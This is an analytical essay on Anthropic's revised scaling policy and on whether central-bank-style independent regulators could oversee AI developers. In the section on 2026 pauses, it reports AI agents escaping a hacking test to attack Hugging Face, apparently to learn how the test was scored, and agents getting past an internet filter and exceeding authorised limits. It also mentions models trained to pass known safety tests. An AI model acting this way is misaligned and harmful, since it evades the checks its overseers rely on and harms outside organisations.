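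He proposes that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". This is sensible, but someone has to decide which reasons are bad, and under every version of the policy the company's own board has decided. The success he cites is also weaker evidence for the new policy than he suggests. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders publicly backed the goal, so he expects embarrassment and performance reviews to achieve most of the same effect. But Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard while the threat to halt training and release was still in force, so nobody can tell how much the threat contributed.

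### A promise its author can rewrite

Critics of the change objected that Anthropic had never made a commitment. They argued that if a company can rewrite the conditions for a pause whenever it likes, it has promised to pause only if its leaders still think pausing is a good idea at the time. If Anthropic had meant "if other companies do the same", they said, it could have written that at the top of the document. Some critics reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Defenders replied that the critics gave few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

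Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he points out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that METR suggested an escape clause for such policies when it introduced the idea in 2023. He is right about the wording, since even under version 1.0 the board could change the policy after consulting the Trust. The critics have the stronger case about what the company led people to believe, because a company that advertises "binding constraints" should expect people to believe it.

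The promise still had some effect. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and people's belief that the commitment was binding probably made it harder to drop. Anthropic also had to explain itself publicly and lost some people's trust. Those consequences may have delayed the revision, but they were far too minor to prevent it.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive as they studied it. They say Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which in its own view would mean losing its place at the frontier. It could keep the commitment and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else instead. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about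 constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw the commitment's withdrawal as a smaller loss than others did.

Their case for the third option has a gap, because the temptation they see in the second remains. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. Its board and the Trust must now approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument, which helps, but neither is a disinterested outsider, as a regulator would be. All three options also leave the decision with Anthropic. Williams and Freund do propose firmer promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat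 but not the new reports. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so this could matter more than anything Anthropic does itself.

### Which cause fits the record

Anthropic attributes the change mainly to its rivals, while Karnofsky describes it "first and foremost" as learning from design flaws. An important lesson was that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A pause would therefore be harder to justify to everyone else, but this is a strange reason to relax a rule, because it did not show that the models were safe or that less demanding safeguards would be enough.

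Much of the rest was already known. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought companies could not secure their models against state-backed theft if AI advanced very quickly. In version 1.0, Anthropic had predicted that security at ASL-4 would probably require new research and several years of planning. A footnote shows that it had also foreseen competition. Withdrawing a promise just before a foreseen burden takes effect is what time inconsistency predicts.

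Anthropic also relaxed two requirements just as they were about to matter. On 10 February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers came from large numbers of users, and hardly at all from a few employees who might steal a model, which may well be correct.

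Other revisions are harder to interpret. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. It then extended the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed margin. It explained that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably, which sounds like honest learning. The remaining promises to delay depend on a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February 2026. Under version 3.4, a model does not cross the threshold merely by making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, if the overall pace of progress stays flat or slows. A model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost would still cross it. Anthropic says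 it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define.

A change of preferences may also have played a part. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and had never wanted companies to pause alone. But he was working with METR when the first policy appeared, so his hopes for it don't establish what Anthropic's leaders intended. Internal forecasts from 2023 would be much better evidence of that. If the leaders expected never to pause alone, the promise was insincere from the start. If they expected to keep it but changed their minds as the sacrifice drew closer, the case for time inconsistency would be strong.

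Another useful test of why Anthropic dropped its promise would be its response to a law that imposed the old rule on every developer. If the reason was a collective action problem, in which each developer would accept restraint if all the others did, Anthropic should support the law and keep supporting it as its own models near the threshold. If Anthropic learned that the rule was badly designed, it should want a different rule even for everybody. If the reason was time inconsistency, it might support the law while the threshold was distant, then object to it once its own release was at stake.

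The record so far partly supports the collective action explanation. Anthropic promises to match competitors who can show their models are safe, and it wrote in version 3.0 that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough. But Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic's campaign for regulation lags behind what its own reasoning requires. Karnofsky doesn't accept the diagnosis. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so they would have to be forced to stop. He also agrees that "We can’t leave this up to the companies".

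Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments shows a weakness in the old design. The company judged its own models and would have faced serious consequences if its verdict was unfavourable. Anthropic dealt with this by removing most of the consequences. It could instead have kept them and let an outsider reach the verdict, although the outsider would still have needed honest access to the company's models and tests.

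### The pauses of 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

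A series of accidents stopped OpenAI's work in 2026. In July, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's incident report and Fortune's coverage of it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

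On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (a form of trial-and-error training) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level in its framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

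On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

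On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. A month later, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy did not require these measures, because the policy's promises to delay concern only what competitors are doing.

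These pauses count against the view that companies never stop unless they are forced to. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would pause alone for a significant time because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since accidents prompted most of these pauses and some lasted only weeks. But OpenAI gave up a planned release, apparently because of internal test results, which is roughly what a good safety framework should lead a company to do.

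Most of the pauses came only after something had gone wrong, whereas a capability threshold is meant to stop work beforehand. An accident also removes doubt about whether the danger is real. Because Hugging Face could go public and everyone could see the danger, OpenAI risked its reputation by continuing as well as by stopping. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may cause no visible incident until someone uses it for that purpose. Leaving the decision to companies therefore worked best where stopping was easiest to justify, and these episodes are weak evidence of what a company would do with an ambiguous test result and a finished product.

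The companies also decided how long to stop. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the agent got past the internet filter 23 days later. A longer pause might not have prevented this, because OpenAI may have fixed one weakness and missed another that more time would not have revealed. But as far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not need anyone else to agree that its fixes were sufficient before it restarted. The September pause is a harder test of its restraint, since OpenAI set no end date and promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, though OpenAI itself will judge when it has met that condition.

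## How giving the decision to another body can help

A government could have another body, rather than developers, decide when it is safe to continue, just as many governments have central banks set interest rates. Central banks are the best-studied case of delegation because economists had a precise theory of why it should help and plenty of inflation data to test it.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

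In the earlier inflation example, a policymaker who shares the public's preferences ends up with inflation of 1, no extra output and a loss of 3. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation relative to employment than the public does.

Suppose the public's loss is still π² + 0.5(y − 2)², but the government hands the decision to a banker whose own loss is π² + 0.25(y − 2)². She cares half as much about output, so she has less to gain from surprise inflation, and people know this when they agree wages. Inflation settles at 0.5 instead of 1, and output is 0 as before. By its own preferences, the public's loss falls from 3 to 0.25 + 2 = 2.25. The banker doesn't need to be unusually honest, because people expect low inflation based on her preferences.

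By this reasoning, a banker who cared only about inflation would be better still, since she would deliver zero inflation and a loss of 2. But economies also suffer shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and somebody has to respond to them. Suppose that after people have agreed wages, a shock raises or lowers output by 3 points, with equal probability:

y = π − expected π + shock

After a bad shock, a policymaker who shares the public's preferences lets inflation rise from 1 to 2, which limits the fall in output to 2 points. The conservative banker lets it rise only from 0.5 to 1.1, and output falls by 2.4. The banker who cares only about inflation does nothing, and output falls by the full 3. Averaged over good and bad shocks, the public's loss is 6 with the policymaker who shares its preferences, 5.49 with the conservative banker and 6.5 with the banker who cares only about inflation.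 Appointing a banker who cares only about inflation is therefore worse than not delegating. Rogoff's general result is that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

### Paying the delegate for results

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid this trade-off in theory. The government appoints a central banker who shares the public's preferences and ties her reward to actual inflation. In the example, her reward falls by 2 for each point of inflation, measured in the same units as the loss. This exactly cancels the temptation to create surprise inflation, so average inflation falls to 0. Because the reduction is the same for every point, she still responds to shocks as the public would want.

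| Who decides | Average inflation | Inflation after a bad shock | Output after a bad shock | Public's loss without shocks | Public's average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker with the public's preferences | 1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| Conservative banker | 0.5 | 1.1 | −2.4 | 2.25 | 5.49 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Banker with the public's preferences and a charge on inflation | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

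*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, by the economist Lars Svensson, shows that a suitable inflation target can have the same effect as a monetary charge, at least if this year's unemployment does not carry over into the next. The government sets the target below the inflation it wants by the expected overshoot. In the example, the government would tell the banker to aim for −1, and inflation would be 0.

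New Zealand adopted something close to Walsh's scheme. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, describe a contract between the government and the governor of the central bank that specified a path for inflation and allowed for supply shocks. They note that the penalty for failure may in practice be dismissal. However, Chortareas and Miller (2000), in *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets*, show that if the government cares about what the contract costs it, the contract doesn't remove all of the excess inflation. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, find that a conservative banker can still be worth having when the government cannot tailor its instructions to every circumstance.

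### Who sets the goal

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it may choose the aims of monetary policy, for example by putting steady output ahead of stable prices. It has instrument independence if it may choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence. The US Federal Reserve had both, because its mandate from Congress was so vague. Rogoff's and Walsh's arguments support only instrument independence. Both require the government to know what the delegate is trying to achieve, and neither gives a reason to let the delegate choose the goal.

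For AI, the goal would be a level of risk that society will tolerate in return for the technology's benefits. The instruments would include testing a model and deciding whether it may be released. Company safety frameworks currently leave both to the developer. OpenAI has written, in a blueprint for federal legislation, that decisions about the pace of AI should come from democratic processes and "not be left to any one lab". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving these decisions to a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. An assembly could plausibly decide how much risk is tolerable, but it would still need a technical body to judge whether a particular model exceeds that level, because it could hardly do so itself several times a month.

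### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries over 1955–88. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were the least independent (New Zealand reformed its central bank later). Growth was no lower and no more erratic in countries with independent banks. Debelle and Fischer, reviewing this and similar work, wrote that independence looked like "a free lunch", though they had doubts.

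*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered up to 72 countries, including many poorer ones. It scored each country's central bank law on four things, which the Cleveland Fed lists as protection for the head of the bank, authority over monetary policy, a mandate focused on price stability, and limits on lending to the government. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governments replaced the governor more often, and this turnover was a better guide to inflation than the law was. This suggests that practice matters more than law where governments do not reliably follow the law. However, turnover is an ambiguous measure because high inflation can also lead governments to replace the governor.

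Later work is more favorable to legal independence. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More effective than we thought*, studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. Carola Binder (2018) used written accounts of events in each country to measure political pressure directly. She found that about a tenth of central banks face such pressure on average, and that it is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, argues from the evidence that independence lowers inflation without hurting output or employment. As research director at the Richmond Fed, she has an interest in that conclusion, but it is also the mainstream view.

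It is harder to establish which parts of independence matter. Debelle and Fischer compared inflation in 17 industrial countries with separate elements of their central bank laws. Low inflation was most closely tied to a legal duty to pursue price stability and to the bank's control over its policy instruments. Each extra provision giving it such control, like the right not to finance the government, went with inflation about one percentage point lower. Rules about who appoints the bank's leaders had no significant relationship with inflation. A more detailed score for the bank's legal objectives had no significant relationship either. These estimates are rough because they cover only 17 countries.

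Debelle and Fischer also found that countries with more independent central banks generally lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s, Germany gave up output worth 3.56% of GDP for each point by which it reduced inflation, while the United States gave up 1.83%. If Germany's famously tough central bank had been more credible, people should have lowered their inflation expectations as soon as it announced its plans, and the loss should have been smaller. Debelle and Fischer conclude that independent banks have to "prove their toughness repeatedly, by being tough". A new AI regulator should expect to have to do the same, and a developer may well test whether it will really stop a launch.

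### A common cause, and what happened in Turkey

Adam Posen (1993), in *Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, objected that central bank independence and low inflation may share a cause. In some countries powerful groups, above all the financial sector, oppose inflation. They secure a law making the central bank independent, but their opposition, rather than the law, keeps inflation low. If so, a country without that political support would gain little by copying the law. Peter Hall made a related argument about Germany, crediting industry-wide wage bargaining at least as much as the central bank for low inflation.

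Debelle and Fischer report several replies. Thomas Havrilesky and James Granato added measures of union power, the government's political leaning and the size of the public sector to the comparison, and none had a significant effect on inflation. This answers Hall's objection better than Posen's, because they did not measure the financial sector's influence. Cukierman and colleagues used a statistical method meant to rule out reverse causation, but the result that Debelle and Fischer cite concerns growth rather than inflation. Debelle and Fischer accept part of the objection, since in their model countries that dislike inflation choose more independent central banks. They add that such a country still does better with a conservative banker than with one who shares its preferences. This result is theoretical, so it shows only that delegation could help.

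Turkey allows a test within one country, where public attitudes to inflation were unlikely to change quickly. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, had served less than five months and had just raised the main interest rate to 19%. His successor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021, even though inflation was rising. Official annual inflation rose from about 16% in March 2021 to more than 85% in October 2022. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan allowed a new team to raise the interest rate from 8.5% to 50%, and inflation fell to about 44% by the end of 2024.

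Energy prices and the pandemic raised inflation everywhere, but it peaked at about 9% in the United States and 11% in the euro area. A more serious complication is that Erdoğan believed high interest rates cause inflation, so he may have been acting on a mistaken theory rather than giving in to a temptation he understood. Either way, control of the central bank made a large difference, which is hard to explain if independence merely reflects public attitudes. Posen was right about the law, though. Turkey's central bank kept its legal authority over its instruments, but this did not help a governor whom the president could replace overnight.

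### What an AI regulator would lack

Central banks that succeeded had several advantages. Their mandate was narrow, statistical offices published a monthly measure of the banks' performance, and the banks controlled their main instrument themselves. A central bank can raise its interest rate without any company's agreement. But it controls only its own instrument. OMFIF's *Building the bridge between authorities* (2026) describes a crisis that began with a British government budget, after which the Bank of England spent a week on emergency repairs.

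A government that creates an independent central bank gives up a decision of its own, whereas a safety regulator restrains someone else, who may have better information, hire more lawyers and want a different outcome. This changes what the regulator's preferences should be. In the invented pledge example, a release was worth $10bn to the company, which expected to bear only $2bn of the harm. If the expected harm to everyone is $15bn and nobody else gains from the release, an official with ordinary preferences would refuse it, so the regulator need not be unusually afraid of AI. Rogoff's remedy becomes relevant if the government is tempted too, for example because its army wants the model. The government would then need a delegate more cautious than itself, but a delegate who cared only about preventing catastrophe would block even a model that could help defend against other dangerous models.

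Independence is also harder to justify for a body that restrains other people. The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner accepts that the Federal Reserve should be independent when it sets interest rates. In *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision* (2024), she questions extending that independence to its supervision of banks, which lets the Fed steer credit, shape markets and set the pace of financial innovation. A safety regulator would have much the same power over AI. Her objection is stronger against a regulator that chooses its own goals than against one whose legislature has decided how much risk is acceptable.

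Some proposals give the regulator no power to enforce its judgment. OpenAI's plan would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. This is like letting a central bank recommend an interest rate but leaving commercial banks to decide whether to adopt it.

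Measuring success may be the hardest problem. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a good regulator and 0.1% with one. Ten years will pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so a safe decade is almost no evidence that the regulator is doing her job. Nobody could write Walsh's contract for such a regulator, because her pay would depend on an event that will probably not happen during her term whatever she does. Excessive caution is also hard to detect, because nobody sees the benefits of a model that she blocked. Debelle and Fischer feared that unaccountable central banks would become too conservative, but the effects of that can at least be seen in unemployment figures.

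A regulator could instead count near misses or failed safety tests. Those figures would be useful, but they measure only what testers know how to look for, and a developer can train a model to pass a known test. Defining what to count is also difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, states that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests borrowing automated monitoring from finance, where computers screen reports of every transaction in US securities markets for signs of manipulation. This could give a regulator daily data on what AI agents do, though not on how likely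 a catastrophe is.

A central bank is also the only issuer of its currency. When Turkey had 85% inflation, Germany was under no pressure to follow. AI developers, however, face pressure to match one another, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the chain from computing hardware to finished products crosses borders and that no organisation controls all of it. An authority with power over one developer would so have a much smaller effect on the overall risk than a central bank has on inflation.

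### Proposals for a central bank of AI

Some people have explicitly proposed a central-bank model for AI. In a letter to the Los Angeles Times (*Letters to the Editor*, 2026), David Schulman asked Congress for an AI board with powers, independence and expertise like the Federal Reserve's. In *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, Lumiere (2026) proposes a safety commission with seven members, fourteen-year terms and its own source of funds, like the Federal Reserve Board. The commission would certify frontier models, so it would control an instrument, unlike CAISI in OpenAI's plan. Long terms and separate funding would help it resist a president or a hostile Congress, but they would not give it a measurable goal. Debelle and Fischer's comparison gives some reason to think that goals and instruments matter more than appointments.

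Bank supervision is a closer model than monetary policy, because supervisors restrain private companies and judge risks that may not materialise for years. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argues for supervising AI developers this way in *AI companies need "close supervision"* (2026), which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Under his proposal, teams of government supervisors would work inside each frontier developer, as they do inside large American banks, and could order it to correct problems. They would also run stress tests. For example, a developer might be given a scenario it had not seen beforehand, in which an AI system had taken control of a power grid, and have to show that its staff could override the system or shut it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already promised outside experts badges, computers and nearly full access, and wants governments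 to make such arrangements official.

Hughes admits that bank supervisors have sometimes identified dangers and failed to act, or given in to pressure from the banks. He would move lead supervisors to a different company every three years, compared with a five-year limit at one American bank regulator. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to a similar proposal by two Wharton professors, objects that supervisors failed to stop Silvergate, Signature and First Republic from borrowing short-term and lending long-term until they collapsed. This criticism is fair, and it applies more strongly to AI, because supervisors missed a well-understood danger in banks whose accounts they could read, and nobody yet has equivalent accounts for an AI model. But supervisors should be compared with developers supervising themselves, and a supervisor who misses some dangers may still catch others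 that a company would prefer to overlook. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, including safety buffers, which might suit AI better because they leave a margin for dangers that supervisors miss.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a regulator funded by the industry. In The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*, he proposes a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers with powers delegated by the state. It would cover any developer whose models scored above a set level on selected tests. He thinks an ordinary government agency would be too slow and lack the right resources. His plan might solve the shortage of expertise, but a regulator funded by the companies it oversees needs strong protection from their influence. The scheme would be voluntary at first,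 although he expects it to become compulsory. According to Lawfare, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has helped to develop a proposal for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would prefer an independent commission, probably with five members, to reduce political pressure. But in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) he doubts that Congress still has the power to create one, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected independent agencies in general while making an exception for the Federal Reserve. Failing that, he would have the president publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without good cause. Sunstein acknowledges that nobody could enforce this promise, so it would share the weakness of the developers' own pledges.

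## Whether delegation only moves the problem to the government

A president who promises not to dismiss a safety regulator can break that promise, much as a developer can break a promise to pause. The economist Bennett McCallum similarly argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts between a government and its central bank do not remove the temptation to break promises but "merely relocate it".

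Walsh's contract, for example, charges the central banker for every point of inflation, but the government has to collect the charge. Once employers and workers have agreed wages expecting zero inflation, the government would gain from a surprise boom, so it has a reason to excuse the banker from paying. In the earlier example, excusing her lowers the loss from 2 to 1.33. Employers and workers can predict this, so inflation returns to 1. McCallum, in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, therefore applies the problem to the bank and the government together. A government that wants a new AI model for its army has much the same temptation as the developer, and it may also have the power to replace the regulator.

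McCallum still wanted to insulate the central bank from politicians. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), he pointed out that looser monetary policy raises output within two or three months, while prices rise only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker causes too much inflation. Releasing an AI model can have the same timing, with revenue at once and harm years later. But this argument doesn't explain why an impatient government would leave the insulated body alone, which was his earlier objection.

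### When an override is worth the trouble

The usual answer is that overriding an authority is harder than breaking a promise. A chief executive can drop a pledge at a board meeting. A government may have to dismiss an official, defend the dismissal in court or pass a law, and it has to do this in public while opponents organise. The authority will hold as long as the government expects to gain less from an override than the attempt would cost. In symbols, this means:

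p × G < C

G is what the government gains if the override takes effect in time, p is the chance that it does, and C is what the government loses by trying.

Suppose an override is worth 10 units to the government and an attempt does it 3 units of harm, perhaps through lost votes or a split in its own party. If a minister can act alone, success is certain and the government comes out 7 ahead. If three bodies have to agree, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the override succeeds one time in eight. The average benefit of an attempt is then only 1.25, which is less than the harm, so the government doesn't try. But one alarming event might sway all three bodies together, so that they either all agree or all refuse. The chance of success then rises to one half, the average benefit rises to 5, and the government goes ahead. Extra vetoes therefore protect a rule much better against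 a faction than against a national panic.

In a 1992 model of monetary policy with large shocks, the economist Susanne Lohmann showed that the best penalty on the government for overriding the central banker is finite. The government leaves the central banker alone in normal times, and in an extreme crisis she gives way just enough to avoid an override, so an outside observer never sees one. The absence of overrides is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is independent, since the regulator may be approving AI models that the government would otherwise have forced through.

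Wood (2006), in a history of the Bank of England, argues that central banks are independent when governments do not need them. England was constantly at war or preparing for war from the Bank's founding in 1694 until 1815. By this reasoning, an AI regulator would be most independent when the government had little use for the most dangerous models, but several governments already regard such models as military assets.

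### What raises the cost

Long, staggered terms slow a government's efforts to replace an agency's leaders. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, so one seat normally comes free every two years. A president can fill two seats in a four-year term and needs almost eight years to appoint a majority, unless governors resign early. But fixed terms achieve little if the president can dismiss governors at will. A law that permits removal only "for cause" requires the president to give a reason, and courts can make him prove it if judges may review it and reinstate the official while the case continues.

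Supermajority requirements increase the number of people who must agree to change a rule. Treaties also require agreement from other countries, which may not share the government's temptation. The European Central Bank owes its independence to an EU treaty, and changing that treaty requires the consent of every member state. A country can still leave a treaty, so a treaty protects a rule only to the extent that the consequences of leaving deter the government.

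People who benefit from a rule may also defend it. Posen thought banks and savers defended low inflation for this reason. Companies that had paid for expensive safeguards might object if the government excused a competitor from a safety rule, but they would have no reason to object if it excused everyone. The rule's other beneficiaries are mostly members of the public who would never learn that it had protected them.

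A legislature usually can't make its own laws permanent. In Britain, one Parliament cannot bind the next. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 normally required two thirds of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. When the government failed to get two thirds in October 2019, Parliament set an election date by passing a short law, which needed only a simple majority. American courts have long accepted that Congress can repeal the acts of an earlier Congress, although the government may have to pay for doing so. In the *Winstar* case of 1996, the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after a new law broke the terms on which they had taken over failing competitors. A legislature that wants to bind its successors more firmly needs a constitutional amendment, which takes a larger majority to pass.

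### What happened to budget rules

Budget rules are a good test of self-restraint because governments have often used them to try to limit their own borrowing. In the EU, the governments bound by the deficit limit also vote on its enforcement. Since the 1990s, they have been supposed to keep deficits to 3% of GDP, and Germany had pressed for fines on euro members that did not. By 2003, both Germany and France were over the limit. The European Commission, which monitors national budgets, recommended moving both a step closer to fines, but on 25 November the finance ministers put the procedure on hold. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. In July 2004 the EU's court annulled the suspension, but it could not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations. Governments loosened the rules the next year.

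After the euro debt crisis, governments made fines harder to block. From 2011, a proposed fine on a euro country took effect unless a weighted majority of governments voted against it. Spain and Portugal then missed their deficit targets and in 2016 faced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2bn for Spain. This time the Commission proposed cancelling the fines, and the ministers agreed. The reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, so the pressure moved to the Commission, which proposed the fines, much as McCallum would have predicted.

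Staff of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, compared national budgets with the main EU rules from 1998 onwards and found that governments complied only slightly more than half the time. The economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that the 3% deficit limit still drew budgets towards it, with fewer large deficits than there would otherwise have been, but also fewer surpluses. Being close to the limit most of the time may be good enough for a budget, but it would be much less reassuring for a rule against releasing models that could cause a catastrophe.

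The US Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985. The act set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991, and a projected miss would trigger automatic spending cuts. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it relied on an official whom Congress could remove. Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 and also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

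| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $144bn | – | $150bn |
| 1988 | $108bn | $144bn | $155bn |
| 1989 | $72bn | $136bn | $153bn |
| 1990 | $36bn | $100bn | $221bn |
| 1991 | $0 | $64bn | $269bn |

By the autumn of 1990, meeting the target would have required automatic cuts of about $85bn. Congress instead replaced the system that limited its own spending, and needed only an ordinary law to do so. The targets may still have restrained Congress for a while, since the deficit fell from about 5% of GDP in 1985 to under 3% in 1989, although economic growth accounts for part of that fall.

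Germany's debt brake, added to the constitution in 2009, limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit after allowing for booms and recessions) to 0.35% of GDP, except in emergencies. In November 2023, the Constitutional Court enforced the limit by stopping the government from moving €60bn of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. A dispute over the resulting budget gap helped bring down the governing coalition a year later.

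Germany partly loosened the debt brake in March 2025. Doubts about American military support had grown, and on 4 March the parties negotiating a new government proposed to exempt most defence spending from the limit and create a €500bn infrastructure fund outside it. The Bundestag approved the amendment two weeks later by 512 votes to 206, and the upper house followed on 21 March. Both votes exceeded the required two thirds. To win the Greens' support, the sponsors had to commit €100bn to climate projects, so the requirement did force a concession. But it caused hardly any delay, because several parties felt the same pressure at once.

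The three records fit the condition that a rule lasts when overriding it is harder than the gain justifies. But it is easy to make them fit afterwards, because nobody measures the gain or the difficulty in advance. Whenever a rule falls, anyone can say that overriding it must have been too easy. The condition is more useful for comparing designs under similar pressure. The German rule, which had an independent court and a two-thirds requirement, withstood an attempt to evade it. Under a rule like the American one, a simple majority could have legalised the same attempt.

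### The president's power to dismiss regulators

For most of the past century, the United States protected many regulators from dismissal. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could bar presidents from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Donald Trump dismissed two commissioners in 2025 without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

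On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that the protection was unconstitutional and overruling the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will the people who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues them on the government's behalf. More generally, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out an instruction from Congress against private parties.

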